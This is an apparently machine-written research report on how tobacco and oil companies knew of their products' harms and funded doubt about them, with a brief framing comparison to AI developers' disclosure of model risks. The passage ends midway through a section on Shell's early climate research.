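# Industry foreknowledge and manufactured doubt in tobacco and fossil fuels, and the comparison with AI developers

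## The claim and how it is tested

In the second half of the twentieth century, cigarette makers and oil companies learned that their products did serious harm, and both industries paid to make the evidence look weaker than it was. Historians, public health researchers and lawyers have since reconstructed this history, largely from the companies' own papers. *Silicosis history*, an account of the lung disease caused by silica dust, describes the same practice as early as 1930, when industry physicians helped to narrow the definition under which sick workers could claim compensation. But the tobacco industry left by far the largest written record, and the lawsuits over oil are still under way, which makes these two the natural cases to compare with a newer industry such as artificial intelligence (AI).

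The charge against a company in such a case consists of four claims: the company knew of a harm (knowledge), it spread doubt about the harm (doubt), the doubt delayed policy (delay), and the delay hurt people who would otherwise have escaped (harm). Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, because any of them can be false while the others are true. A memo showing that the company knew of the harm does not prove the other three claims, since a company may know of a harm and publish it. A campaign of doubt may reach lawmakers who had already made up their minds, and a law that came ten years late might have done little good ten years earlier.

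Delay is the hardest link to prove, because it depends on what governments would have done otherwise. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* documents close coordination among company scientists, lawyers and executives preparing to address an expert committee, but acknowledges that the written record alone cannot show that their presentations changed the outcome. Harm is difficult to prove for a different reason. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, trace trillions of dollars in losses from extreme heat to the emissions of individual fossil fuel companies. Because the calculation is based on emissions, a company that had never said anything about climate would be assigned the same losses.

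Plaintiffs must therefore connect the deception to the damage, and *Liability for Public Deception* (Wentz and Franta, 2022) examines how they did so in earlier lawsuits. According to Columbia Law School's summary, *New Article Examines How Plaintiffs Can Establish Causation in Fossil Fuel Disinformation Lawsuits* (2022), courts in tobacco, lead paint and opioid cases could infer the connection from several kinds of evidence together: the scale of the messaging, the company's own assessments of whether it worked, polling, and expert testimony. This inference is much looser than the chemistry or epidemiology at either end of the causal chain.

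The chain is also why this report includes AI. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, are well placed to notice a dangerous property of a model before outsiders do, because they hold the model and test it first. Such a warning helps only if the developers share it and others act on it. Many AI developers say openly that their products may be dangerous, which cigarette makers did not do at a comparable stage, so proof that "they knew" would settle very little about them. The important questions are whether they share everything they know and whether lawmakers, rivals and the companies themselves act on it.

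### Two timelines

In *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, Galison and Proctor date the start of the tobacco campaign to the early 1950s, when cigarette makers began responding to unfavorable findings by calling for more research.

- 1950: British and American studies link cigarettes with lung cancer.
- 1954: Cigarette makers begin paying for research through what became the Council for Tobacco Research.
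- 1964: The US Surgeon General concludes that smoking causes lung cancer.
- By 1965: Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco recognise internally that nicotine is addictive.
- 1994: An anonymous source passes Brown & Williamson papers to outside researchers.
- 1998: Settlements with US states oblige the companies to open their litigation documents.
- 2006: A federal judge rules that the major cigarette makers broke US racketeering law by deceiving the public.

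Most of the early dates for oil come from *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023). The 1959 entry comes from *New Evidence Strengthens the Case for Climate Accountability*, an account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. The court entries come from *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026).

- 1950s: The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, becomes aware of possible man-made warming.
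- 1959: Scientists warn fossil fuel executives about rising carbon dioxide.
- 1977: Exxon scientists are by now warning the company's executives.
- 1982: Exxon circulates warming projections widely among its managers.
- 1989: Mobil's climate advertorials, paid advertisements laid out like editorials, begin in *The New York Times*.
- 1990: The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel, concludes that the warming is real.
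- 1995: The IPCC concludes that people are contributing to it.
- 1999: Exxon and Mobil merge.
- 2015: Journalists publish internal Exxon papers.
- 2018: The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sue ExxonMobil and Suncor.
- 2026: The US Supreme Court hears argument on 5 October over whether such suits may proceed, and has not ruled by early December.

### Degrees of knowing

Foreknowledge means what a company's own staff or advisers had concluded about a product's harm before the public or regulators acted on it. It ranges from weak to strong. In the weakest case, one scientist suspects harm and writes it down. In a stronger case, a research department investigates and reaches a conclusion. Once executives are told, the company can hardly claim ignorance. In the strongest case, the company plans its business around the finding, for instance by allowing for higher seas when it designs a coastal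 plant. Spending money to prepare for a forecast is good evidence that the company believed it, though not conclusive. ExxonMobil responded to such examples by saying that planners of any major project consider a range of factors.

The date when an organization "knew" of a harm means little without the degree of knowledge it refers to. Proctor complains that tobacco companies defend themselves in court by pointing out that 90 percent of Americans in the 1950s had heard that smoking causes lung cancer. He is right that hearing a claim is different from believing it, but the same caution has to apply to the companies. Supran and colleagues write in their summary that the American Petroleum Institute had "known" since at least the 1950s that fossil fuels could warm the planet, and in the body of the paper that it had been "aware of potential" warming. The second wording is safer, because a trade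 association that has heard a warning has a much lower degree of knowledge than a company whose own scientists have done the calculations.

Whether a company had foreknowledge also depends on whom it is compared with. Exxon was ahead of its customers, but not of scientists outside the company. Supran and colleagues found that Exxon's scientists projected average warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matches the independent projections of the time within the margin of error. Five of the twelve documents containing these projections were peer-reviewed papers that any climate scientist could read. Nicotine looks different, because *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) reports that Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco recognized it was addictive more than thirty years before the paper was published, while the US Surgeon General did not formally call it addictive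 until 1988.

Withholding an unpublished finding calls for a different accusation than contradicting a published one. A company that withholds a finding deprives scientists and regulators of it. When a company contradicts a published finding, it misleads people who do not read journals, but those who do can still object.

### What counts as manufactured doubt

In this report, manufactured doubt means a funded effort to make a scientific finding look less certain than its funders have reason to think it is. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) defines it more narrowly, as "the deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts" in the service of an agenda, often a financial one. That covers much of what happened but leaves out some of the cleverest tactics, which did not require altering facts. By Proctor's account, the Council for Tobacco Research generally let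 its grantees publish whatever they found, and much of their work was excellent, but the money went to questions that could not hurt cigarettes. The broader definition includes such spending because it depends on what the funders had reason to think.

The claim does not cover honest uncertainty. A company that voiced doubts about global warming in 1980 shared them with respected scientists. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, therefore excused any doubt that warming was real in documents up to 1990, and any doubt that people were causing it up to 1995, the years in which the IPCC first reached each conclusion. These cut-offs are crude, but they err in ExxonMobil's favour, since many scientists had reached these conclusions earlier.

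Ordinary lobbying also falls outside the claim. A company may fully accept the science and still argue that a carbon tax costs too much, and that argument can be wrong or selfish without misleading anyone about the facts. The distinction is sometimes unclear. Supran and Oreskes also counted as doubt any statement that warming might be too hard or too costly to stop, while granting that technical evidence alone cannot settle that question. Their figures on it therefore deserve less weight than their figures on whether warming is real and human-caused.

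Silence on a subject also does not count as doubt, because it gives readers nothing to believe or disbelieve. For example, Supran and Oreskes found 24 ExxonMobil documents that discussed stranded assets, meaning oil and gas reserves that climate policy might leave unsellable, but no advertorial that mentioned them. Investors may have a grievance about that omission, even though it did not create doubt.

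One way to detect manufactured doubt is to look for its usual techniques. Goldberg and Vandenberg compiled 28 of them from the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute think tank and its associated scientists. All five cases involved attacks on study designs, the recruitment of reputable supporters, misrepresented data, hyperbolic language and influence over government. They take these five shared techniques as the strongest indication that doubt is manufactured. But they chose cases already notorious for deception and did not compare them with any honest company. A firm with a good case also criticises weak studies, hires respected experts and lobbies. Goldberg and Vandenberg also acknowledge that intent cannot always be determined from an organisation's actions. The list is therefore useful mainly as a guide to where to look.

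### Comparing private and public statements

A better test is to compare what an organization said privately with what it said publicly on the same question at the same time. If the two views differ, the public doubt was probably not sincere, and we can conclude this without guessing what anyone was thinking.

Supran and Oreskes ran the test on 187 documents. They sorted them into internal papers, peer-reviewed publications, other publications and advertorials in *The New York Times*, then coded each by whether it acknowledged or doubted that warming is real and human-caused. After they set aside reasonable doubt, 80 percent of the internal documents and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, and 81 percent expressed doubt.

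The gap between the internal documents and the advertorials is very large, but the test also requires that both came from the same body at the same time. The internal documents begin in 1977 and the advertorials in 1989, so a company that had changed its mind might show a similar gap. Supran and Oreskes checked this and found the same trend among documents whose dates overlap. The "same body" condition is harder to meet. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and the Independent Petroleum Association of America, a lobbying group, objected that Exxon had done most of the research while Mobil had placed most of the advertorials. This is a fair objection to any claim that "ExxonMobil" contradicted itself before the merger, but it doesn't apply to what the merged company printed after 1999, when it had Exxon's research in its own files.

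One of the two authors coded everything, and the other independently coded a sample of 36, with about 90 percent agreement. Both have since given expert input to lawsuits against the industry, but they published the quotations behind every classification, so a sceptic can repeat the coding.

The test can also miss a guilty company, because if nobody wrote down a conclusion, there is no private record to compare with the company's public statements. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* describes lawyers who steered company scientists away from certain lines of research, and argues that a company that truly disbelieved the case against smoking would have had no reason to fear the results. This is suggestive but weaker than a direct admission, since a cautious lawyer might worry about how one stray result would look to a jury even when the client is sincere. A company can also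 be more alarmed in public than in private, so anyone who applies the test to AI developers has to look for mismatches in both directions.

### Where the evidence comes from

All of this depends on which documents outsiders get to see. Historically, leaks have come first, and they reflect what the leaker chose to release. The Brown & Williamson collection combined documents from an anonymous source, from Congress and from the private files of a former British American Tobacco officer. None of these sources was intended to provide a representative sample.

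Documents that companies surrender in lawsuits are far more plentiful. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* puts the tobacco total at over 47 million pages, but the collection is incomplete. Companies withhold papers as privileged communications with their lawyers, and *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris, notes that they often use this label to keep documents from the public. The same study found company documents on its subject only up to 2006. Firms that nobody sued are missing. For that reason, *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* could say little about the history of Imperial Tobacco, JTI or Swedish Match, and *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China* had the same problem with British American Tobacco's Chinese subsidiary. Some companies also destroyed documents.

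These gaps mostly hide misconduct, so the archive probably understates it. The way documents are selected can also overstate it, which researchers mention less. Plaintiffs' lawyers request papers that will help them win, and historians then search the result by keyword. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* rests on about 1,000 of those millions of documents. Someone looking for a conspiracy in 47 million pages is likely to find some sentences that fit.

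ExxonMobil makes roughly this complaint, that its accusers relied on "deliberately cherry-picked statements", and it put some internal papers online so that people could judge for themselves. Archives like this are flawed because the company decides what goes in. That matters less here than one might expect, because 22 of the 32 internal documents that Supran and Oreskes analysed were among those ExxonMobil had offered in its own defence. But 32 documents, dated from 1977 to 2002, is still a worryingly small sample of 25 years of internal discussion at a very large company, and outsiders cannot tell how typical they are.

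Published scientific papers are the easiest source to check. They can show what a company's scientists were willing to say publicly, but not how its executives interpreted it.

The evidence is also uneven across industries. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* counted 361 studies published up to April 2011. Of these, 90 percent (325) used tobacco company documents and another 6 percent used drug company documents. The Exxon documents surfaced later. General claims about how companies behave when their products turn out to be dangerous therefore rest largely on evidence from cigarette makers, whom the courts forced to open their files.

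## What tobacco companies knew about cancer and addiction

Lung cancer was a rare cause of death in the United States in 1900. By 1935 it killed an estimated 4,000 Americans a year, and within another decade the estimate had nearly tripled. Cigarette consumption had risen first, from about 49 per person in 1900 to more than 1,300 in 1930. These figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D.*, the testimony of a Harvard historian of medicine for the government against the cigarette makers. Doctors had several other explanations for the increase: X-rays caught tumours that would once have been missed, people lived long enough to develop cancer, and cars and asphalt had polluted the air. Some surgeons blamed cigarettes because nearly all their lung cancer patients smoked, but many people without lung cancer smoked too.

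### The published science

A case-control study compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. German researchers published studies of this kind in 1939 and 1943, though according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, English-language scientists rarely cited them until much later.

Two larger studies followed in 1950. Ernst Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a surgeon who smoked heavily and doubted that cigarettes were to blame, collected smoking histories from 684 lung cancer patients in American hospitals and compared them with those of patients who did not have the disease. The lung cancer patients included many heavy smokers and very few non-smokers. Wynder and Graham concluded that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer but could not be the only one, since some non-smokers got the disease and many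 heavy smokers did not.

In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill studied nearly 650 men with lung cancer and reached the same conclusion a few months later. They worried that sick people might exaggerate their smoking, and that interviewers who knew the diagnosis might press them harder. According to Brandt, they therefore kept the diagnosis from the interviewers. *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010* notes that they had been unaware of the American study.

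One serious remaining objection was that some people might have a physical constitution that inclined them both to smoke and to develop cancer. In 1952, with nearly 1,500 cases, Doll and Hill replied that they knew of no evidence for such a constitution, and that even if it existed, something in the environment must have changed to make lung cancer so much more common. They also began asking some 40,000 British doctors about their smoking and then tracked who died. By 1956 heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at about twenty times the rate of non-smokers, according to *Chronology of External Events* (1994), a timeline from a tobacco litigation file. Faulty memory could not explain this result, because the doctors had described their habits before they fell ill.

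The 1953 mouse experiment addressed a different gap in the evidence, which was whether smoke contained a substance that could cause cancer. Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger painted tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice, and many of the mice developed skin cancer. Painting tar on a mouse's skin is a poor model of a person inhaling smoke, but the result made it much harder to argue that the link between smoking and cancer was purely statistical.

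Official bodies took longer to say that smoking caused lung cancer. Britain's Medical Research Council judged in June 1957 that the relationship between the two was one of "direct cause and effect". A month later the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, called excessive smoking one of the causes of lung cancer, and in 1959 he called smoking the principal factor in its increase. His successor, Luther Terry, wrote in the foreword to the U.S. Public Health Service report (1964) that he had appointed a committee to review all the evidence and, if possible, reach definitive conclusions.

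The tobacco industry had approved the appointments of the committee's ten members, according to a *Life* article reproduced in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. The committee judged the existing studies against stated criteria, such as whether they agreed, how strong the association was, and whether the smoking came before the disease. After 14 months, it concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men and that the effect of smoking far outweighs all other factors. It put the average male smoker's risk at nine to ten times that of a non-smoker.

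### What company scientists wrote about cancer

The earliest important company document is a 1953 literature survey by Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds who later became its director of research and development. Teague reviewed 78 scientific papers on smoking and cancer. He concluded that studies of patients "tend to confirm" a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer, and that animal tests, though inconclusive, indicated the probable presence of carcinogens (cancer-causing substances) in tobacco. The survey used published research that chemists outside the company could also read. It is evidence that one employee found the published case fairly persuasive, but it does not establish what executives believed in 1953. An industry lawyer later maintained that many officials at the time expected the charges against smoking to be proven false, which is quite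 possible.

By 1956 Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, had found several polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of chemicals that includes known carcinogens, in the smoke of the company's Camel cigarettes. He wrote that Reynolds needed a method to remove them completely or almost completely. His knowledge was stronger than Teague's because it came from laboratory work on the product, not just published research, and led to a recommendation.

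In 1958 British tobacco scientists, including a researcher from British American Tobacco, toured laboratories in the United States and Canada and met leading scientists inside and outside the industry. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. The report contains opinions rather than new data, and the Medical Research Council had published the same opinion a year earlier. But it means that after 1958 British American Tobacco could not plausibly say it thought the experts were evenly split.

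The best-known cancer memo came from Philip Morris. On 15 November 1961 its research director, Helmut Wakeham, told the company's research and development committee that his laboratory had confirmed at least trace amounts of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke. According to *Ashes to Ashes*, Kluger's history of the American cigarette industry, Wakeham thought smoking did more to promote tumours than to start them. He proposed a research programme to develop a "medically acceptable" cigarette, with less irritation, better control of nicotine and fewer carcinogens. Reducing the carcinogens would take seven to ten years, because they occurred in practically every class of compound in smoke, often the same classes that gave it flavour.

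Nearly 27 years later, Philip Morris's lawyers argued that nothing in the memo indicated that Wakeham thought these animal carcinogens caused cancer in people. They added that the presence of the compounds in minute amounts was no secret. Both points have some merit, since Wakeham did not write that cigarettes were killing customers, and outsiders had identified several carcinogens in smoke by 1957. But Kluger asks why a research director would want to spend up to a decade removing the compounds if the amounts were trivial, and the lawyers' reading makes that proposal very hard to explain.

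The memo also reached decision-makers. Joseph Cullman, the company's president, often attended the monthly seminars at which Wakeham briefed executives on technical matters, including health, though that does not prove he read this memo. A few months after Wakeham wrote it, Cullman told shareholders that there was "no clinical proof" that smoking causes lung cancer. His statement was defensible if "proof" meant complete certainty, but his listeners were unlikely to guess that his research director wanted a major programme to remove carcinogens from the smoke.

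Philip Morris tried to make a less risky cigarette. In the early 1960s it released two brands with more elaborate filters, but both sold poorly. Its lawyers feared that advertising any health benefit would concede that smokers who took in more tar ran a greater risk. The filter designs are the strongest sign that the company foresaw the danger, which its president was minimising in public.

When Rodgman returned to the subject at Reynolds in 1962, he called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". He reported that much of his department's data on smoke remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or material that the company might patent. In an extract reproduced on SourceWatch's *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem*, he asked whether a company that pleaded "Not proven" could justify keeping such data to itself. It was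 already public knowledge that smoke contained carcinogens, but Reynolds was withholding detailed chemistry that could have helped outside scientists work out how smoke causes disease.

### What they wrote about nicotine

The companies had a much clearer lead on addiction. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, which also drew on confidential research reports, found the same view at both Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco, so the evidence doesn't rest only on the wording of one lawyer who was not a pharmacologist. Yeaman's seniority also means that the idea had spread from the laboratory to the people who set legal strategy.

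Six months later the Surgeon General's committee publicly reached the opposite conclusion. Its chapter *Characterization of the Tobacco Habit and Beneficial Effects of Tobacco* classed smoking as a habituation, a weaker kind of dependence than addiction. The disagreement may be partly verbal, since the committee used technical definitions and Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's lawyer, may have meant "addictive" in the everyday sense. Even so, the government gave smokers a less alarming answer about whether quitting would be hard than the company's executives could have got from Yeaman.

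Companies also knew they could adjust how much nicotine a cigarette delivered. Better control over nicotine was one of the three aims in Wakeham's 1961 memo, and in 1963 he wrote that Philip Morris could make "a fairly tasty low nicotine product" if forced to. Consumer magazines had published nicotine measurements for years, so outsiders could see that brands differed, but not whether a manufacturer had chosen the level deliberately. In 1996 former Philip Morris scientists described in detail how the company controlled nicotine levels. The company still denied afterward, in a court filing, that it "controls" the nicotine content of its cigarettes.

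### The gaps in years

For cancer, the size of the gap depends on when one considers the science settled, and the racketeering trial produced two answers. Brandt testified that researchers had reached a "categorical understanding" of the link by late 1953, though under questioning he acknowledged "a group of skeptics", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link*. Judge Gladys Kessler, who ruled against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), found no consensus until the 1964 report, but found that the companies had recognised the growing evidence internally before then.

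| Subject | Company document | Public event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Teague's survey, 1953 | Case-control studies, 1950 | Company 3 years behind |
| Cancer | British scientists' tour, 1958 | Medical Research Council statement, 1957 | Company 1 year behind |
| Cancer | Wakeham's memo, 1961 | Surgeon General's committee, 1964 | Company 2 years ahead |
| Cancer | Teague's survey, 1953 | Surgeon General's committee, 1964 | Company 11 years ahead |
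| Addiction | Yeaman's memo, 1963 | Surgeon General calls nicotine addictive, 1988 | Company 25 years ahead |
| Nicotine control | Wakeham's memo, 1961 | Former scientists describe the methods, 1996 | Company 35 years ahead |

The 11-year figure is the least fair to the companies, because it compares one chemist's tentative reading with a national committee's conclusion. A fairer comparison puts company scientists roughly level with outside scientists on cancer, and at most a few years ahead of the US government. The 25-year figure for addiction is also somewhat too high, because the American Psychiatric Association listed tobacco dependence as a disorder in 1980. Using that date would cut the lead to 17 years, which is still a very long time for a company to know its customers were at risk of addiction.

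The companies' public position lagged much further behind their private one. In April 1994, 31 years after Yeaman's memo, seven tobacco executives told Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Philip Morris first acknowledged the medical consensus on cancer on its website in October 1999, 46 years after Teague's survey and 38 after Wakeham's memo. Four months later, a letter to the US securities regulator on the company's behalf denied that this amounted to a public admission that cigarettes cause illness.

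### "Not proven"

The companies' scientific defence was that statistics cannot establish causation and that nobody had shown how smoke turns a healthy cell into a cancerous one. This was reasonable in 1950, when Wynder and Graham were themselves cautious and the idea of a cancer-prone constitution deserved an answer. It became less reasonable as the doctors' study, the animal experiments and the chemistry all added evidence that smoking causes cancer. People also do not usually need to know the mechanism before acting on a strong association, especially when they can avoid the danger simply by giving something up.

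Company scientists did not find the defence convincing either. Rodgman thought the evidence overwhelming two years before the Surgeon General's committee reported. In 1963 Wakeham warned his superiors that critics would next argue that compounds in smoke helped other substances to cause cancer, a hypothesis he said would be "hard to contest". In July 1961 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, had announced that recent findings "weaken rather than support" the claim that smoking was a major contributor to lung cancer. The press release appears in *The Defendants Caused the Charged Mailings and Wire Transmissions*, part of the government's proposed findings in the racketeering case. Wakeham did not write his memo until that November, but the announcement is hard to reconcile with what Rodgman and the British visitors had already written.

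Even most of the outside scientists whom the industry funded disagreed with it about the dangers of smoking. In *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards*, Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues (1991) surveyed researchers with grants from the Council for Tobacco Research. The vast majority believed that smoking is an addiction that causes a wide range of serious and often fatal diseases. According to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*, 93 percent strongly believed that smoking causes most lung cancer deaths. The industry responded that it funded studies without regard to their results. That may well be true of individual grants, but it does not explain why the companies still treated the question as open when most of the experts they had chosen did not. The survey is much weaker evidence about the 1950s, since by 1991 almost any group of medical researchers would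 have given similar answers.

### "Everyone knew"

In court, the companies have also argued that smokers knew the risks and accepted them. There is a good deal of evidence for this. In U.S. News & World Report's *The Truth About Smoking and Cancer* (1957), the director of the National Cancer Institute put the chance of getting lung cancer at 1 in 275 for a non-smoker, and the chance of dying from it at 1 in 10 for someone who smoked two packs a day or more. *Reader's Digest* and *Time* had run alarming articles even earlier. From 1966 every American pack carried a warning. Someone who started smoking in 1970 almost certainly knew that doctors thought it was dangerous.

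The Stanford historian Robert Proctor summarised the combined defence as "everyone knew but no one had proof" in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if the evidence was too weak to convince companies with hundreds of scientists, it is odd to blame customers for failing to act on it.

Opinion polls also count against the claim that everyone knew. In January 1954, the month of the industry's reassuring "Frank Statement" advertisement, Gallup found that 41 percent of Americans thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer, a large share for such a recent discovery but not a majority. The companies' own polling is more damaging, because it gave them reason to think many customers did not understand the risk. A 1959 survey for Philip Morris found that smokers considered cigarettes "bad for you" in a general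 way but were surprisingly unconcerned about their health. In a 1970 study for Reynolds, 68 percent of smokers either agreed that smoking in moderation is safe or did not know.

Some of this confusion came from the scientists. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* points out that Wynder and Graham in 1950, a government study group in 1956 and Burney in 1957 all warned about "excessive" smoking. A person who smoked ten cigarettes a day could conclude that these warnings didn't apply to them.

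The defence is weakest on addiction. The 1966 label stated only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health" and did not mention that quitting might be hard. Even the Surgeon General's report described tobacco as habit-forming rather than addictive. People who think they can quit before they get ill may accept a risk they would otherwise refuse, and in 1994 the companies were still telling them that nicotine was not addictive.

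## What oil companies knew about global warming

Cigarette makers learned that nicotine was addictive largely from their own research, whereas oil companies learned about global warming mostly from outside scientists, many of whom were telling governments the same thing. Burning coal, oil or gas releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which lets sunlight in but absorbs some of the heat that the Earth gives off. Some scientists had known this since the nineteenth century, as Bonneuil, Choquet and Franta (2021) point out in *Early warnings and emerging accountability*, a history of the French oil company Total. In 1950 it was much less clear how fast CO2 was building up in the air or how much warming would follow.

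### Warnings from outside

The first known industry money for climate research came through the Air Pollution Foundation, which Los Angeles business leaders founded in 1953 to reduce smog. Its donors came to include Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the American Petroleum Institute (API). In 1954 Samuel Epstein, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, asked the foundation to pay for a study of carbon in the air. The climate news site DeSmog reproduces his proposal in *New Evidence Reveals Fossil Fuel Industry Sponsored Climate Science in 1954* (2024). Epstein wrote that tree rings already showed a change that coal and petroleum could explain, and that the consequences for climate might "ultimately prove of considerable significance to civilization".

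The foundation granted $13,814 for a young researcher, Charles David Keeling, to measure CO2 across the western United States. He found about 310 parts per million (ppm) in the afternoon air almost everywhere he went, which suggested that careful readings from one place could track the whole atmosphere. His later, federally funded measurements in Hawaii showed CO2 rising year after year.

The oil industry may not have learned much from this. The president of Union Oil sat on the foundation's board, and an API official joined its technical committee in August 1955. But Epstein was applying to a group concerned with smog, and DeSmog acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the trustees read what they received. The API also paid for carbon research at Epstein's laboratory. The scientists there told it that fossil fuels were raising CO2 levels, but their proposal did not mention the climate.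 Franta writes in *How the Most Important Fact of Global Warming Has Been Obscured* that "exact knowledge" of the dangers developed as early as the 1950s, but that description is too strong for these exchanges.

Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, gave the industry a much more direct warning in 1959, at a symposium that the API had organised with Columbia University's business school. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, the audience of more than 300 included executives, government officials, economists and historians. Teller explained how CO2 traps heat and recommended replacing fossil fuels. Supran later told the Senate Budget Committee that Teller had warned of warming "sufficient to melt the ice cap and submerge New York". The executives who heard him may not have taken all of it seriously. *Edward Teller's 1959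 Warning about Global Warming* (Appell, 2018) notes that he used the same talk to propose some wild applications for nuclear bombs. The talk was also public, since a commercial publisher printed it the following year.

In 1965 President Johnson's science advisers reported that CO2 would rise by close to 25 percent by 2000, which might be enough to produce "measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate". Shortly afterwards Frank Ikard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, described their findings at its annual meeting. According to Franta, Ikard told members that a non-polluting way to power cars, buses and trucks was "likely to become a national necessity".

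The API also paid consultants for advice on CO2. In 1968 Elmer Robinson and R.C. Robbins of the Stanford Research Institute told it that CO2 deserved as much concern as smog and soot, according to Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar*. Inside Climate News also quotes their cautious forecast that if CO2 kept rising at the same rate, "it is likely that noticeable increases in temperature could occur". They still recommended developing technology to control CO2 emissions. It is less clear which member companies saw the report. Total belonged to the API through a subsidiary, and Bonneuil and colleagues say only that it "may have had access".

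Evidence about the coal and car industries is thinner. According to Supran and colleagues, the coal industry had been aware of global warming since at least the 1960s, and electric utilities, General Motors and Ford since at least the 1970s. These dates come from the earliest documents researchers have found, so the companies may have known earlier. The car makers' gifts to the Air Pollution Foundation in the 1950s don't establish that they knew about warming, because the money was for work on smog. In 1969, Victor Erickson of the US Department of Commerce told mining engineers at their annual meeting that "entirely new approaches" might be needed. He was considering two possibilities, that CO2 would warm the Earth or that particles in the air would cool it.

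### Exxon's own research

In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon's research company, briefed the corporation's Management Committee. A written version from June 1978 survives. Black told the executives that scientists generally agreed that people were most likely to affect the global climate through CO2 from fossil fuels. He said that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm most of the Earth by 2 to 3°C, and the poles by two or three times as much. He also projected that CO2 would reach five times its preindustrial level if fossil fuel production grew until about 2060, and would still roughly double if production began to fall in 2025.

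After this briefing Exxon's top managers could not claim ignorance. But Black was summarising other people's work. One of his graphs, from a paper the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell had published four months earlier, showed CO2 making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Warming was also the mainstream scientific view. Only about 14 percent of the scientific papers published between 1965 and 1977 anticipated cooling, although some popular magazines were predicting an ice age.

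Exxon then began its own research. In 1979 it fitted a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, with instruments to measure CO2 in the air and surface seawater along the ship's route. Exxon wanted to learn how much of the gas the oceans absorb, then one of the largest uncertainties in climate science. The project collected data and did not produce a forecast. It is good evidence that Exxon took the question seriously, though any oceanographer would have welcomed such work. Exxon's scientists also suggested testing vintage wine to find out whether deforestation, rather than fossil fuels, was responsible for the extra CO2. That study apparently never started, and Exxon cut its CO2 research in 1982.

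Other Exxon staff were working out what the science meant for the business. In October 1979 Steve Knisely, of the company's Planning Engineering Division, calculated that the world could burn only about 20 percent of its recoverable fossil fuel before CO2 doubled. He expected noticeable temperature changes around 2010, when he projected that CO2 would reach 400 ppm. According to Bonneuil and colleagues, it reached that level in 2015. Knisely considered 440 ppm relatively safe, but staying below it would require sources other than fossil fuels to supply half the world's energy by 2010. Such a limit on fossil fuel use probably mattered more to an oil company than any temperature forecast. The study also included much more speculative ideas, such as that melting ice caps could trigger major increases in earthquakes and volcanic activity.

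The best-known Exxon document is a 1982 primer on the greenhouse effect, which was marked as proprietary but circulated widely among the company's managers. Its temperature forecast apparently came from Exxon's own Corporate Planning Department, and a manager presented the graph of that forecast at an internal conference two years later. The primer also warned that "once the effects are measurable, they might not be reversible". In ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985, Exxon's scientists estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995, within that range, that it had detected a human effect.

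Other companies learned some of this through the API, whose "CO2 and Climate Task Force", formed by the late 1970s, had members from many of the major oil companies. According to Brewminate's *What Big Oil Knew about Climate Change in Its Own Words*, the Stanford engineer John Laurmann told the group in 1980 that warming would be "barely noticeable" by 2005 but would become dangerous later in the century. Bernard Tramier, former environmental director of the French oil company Elf, remembers Exxon briefing most of the world's large oil companies at a meeting in Houston in 1984. He recalled this 36 years later, but his account fits with what Elf did next.

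### Shell, Total and Elf

Shell commissioned advice on climate before Exxon did. In 1965 Victor Rothschild, the chairman of Shell Research, asked the British scientist James Lovelock to study how burning fossil fuels affected the atmosphere. DeSmog's *The Lovelock Papers* (2026) published the first of the resulting reports in full. In June 1966 Lovelock wrote of "the almost certain fact that the climate is worsening" and of the "probability" that burning fuel was responsible.

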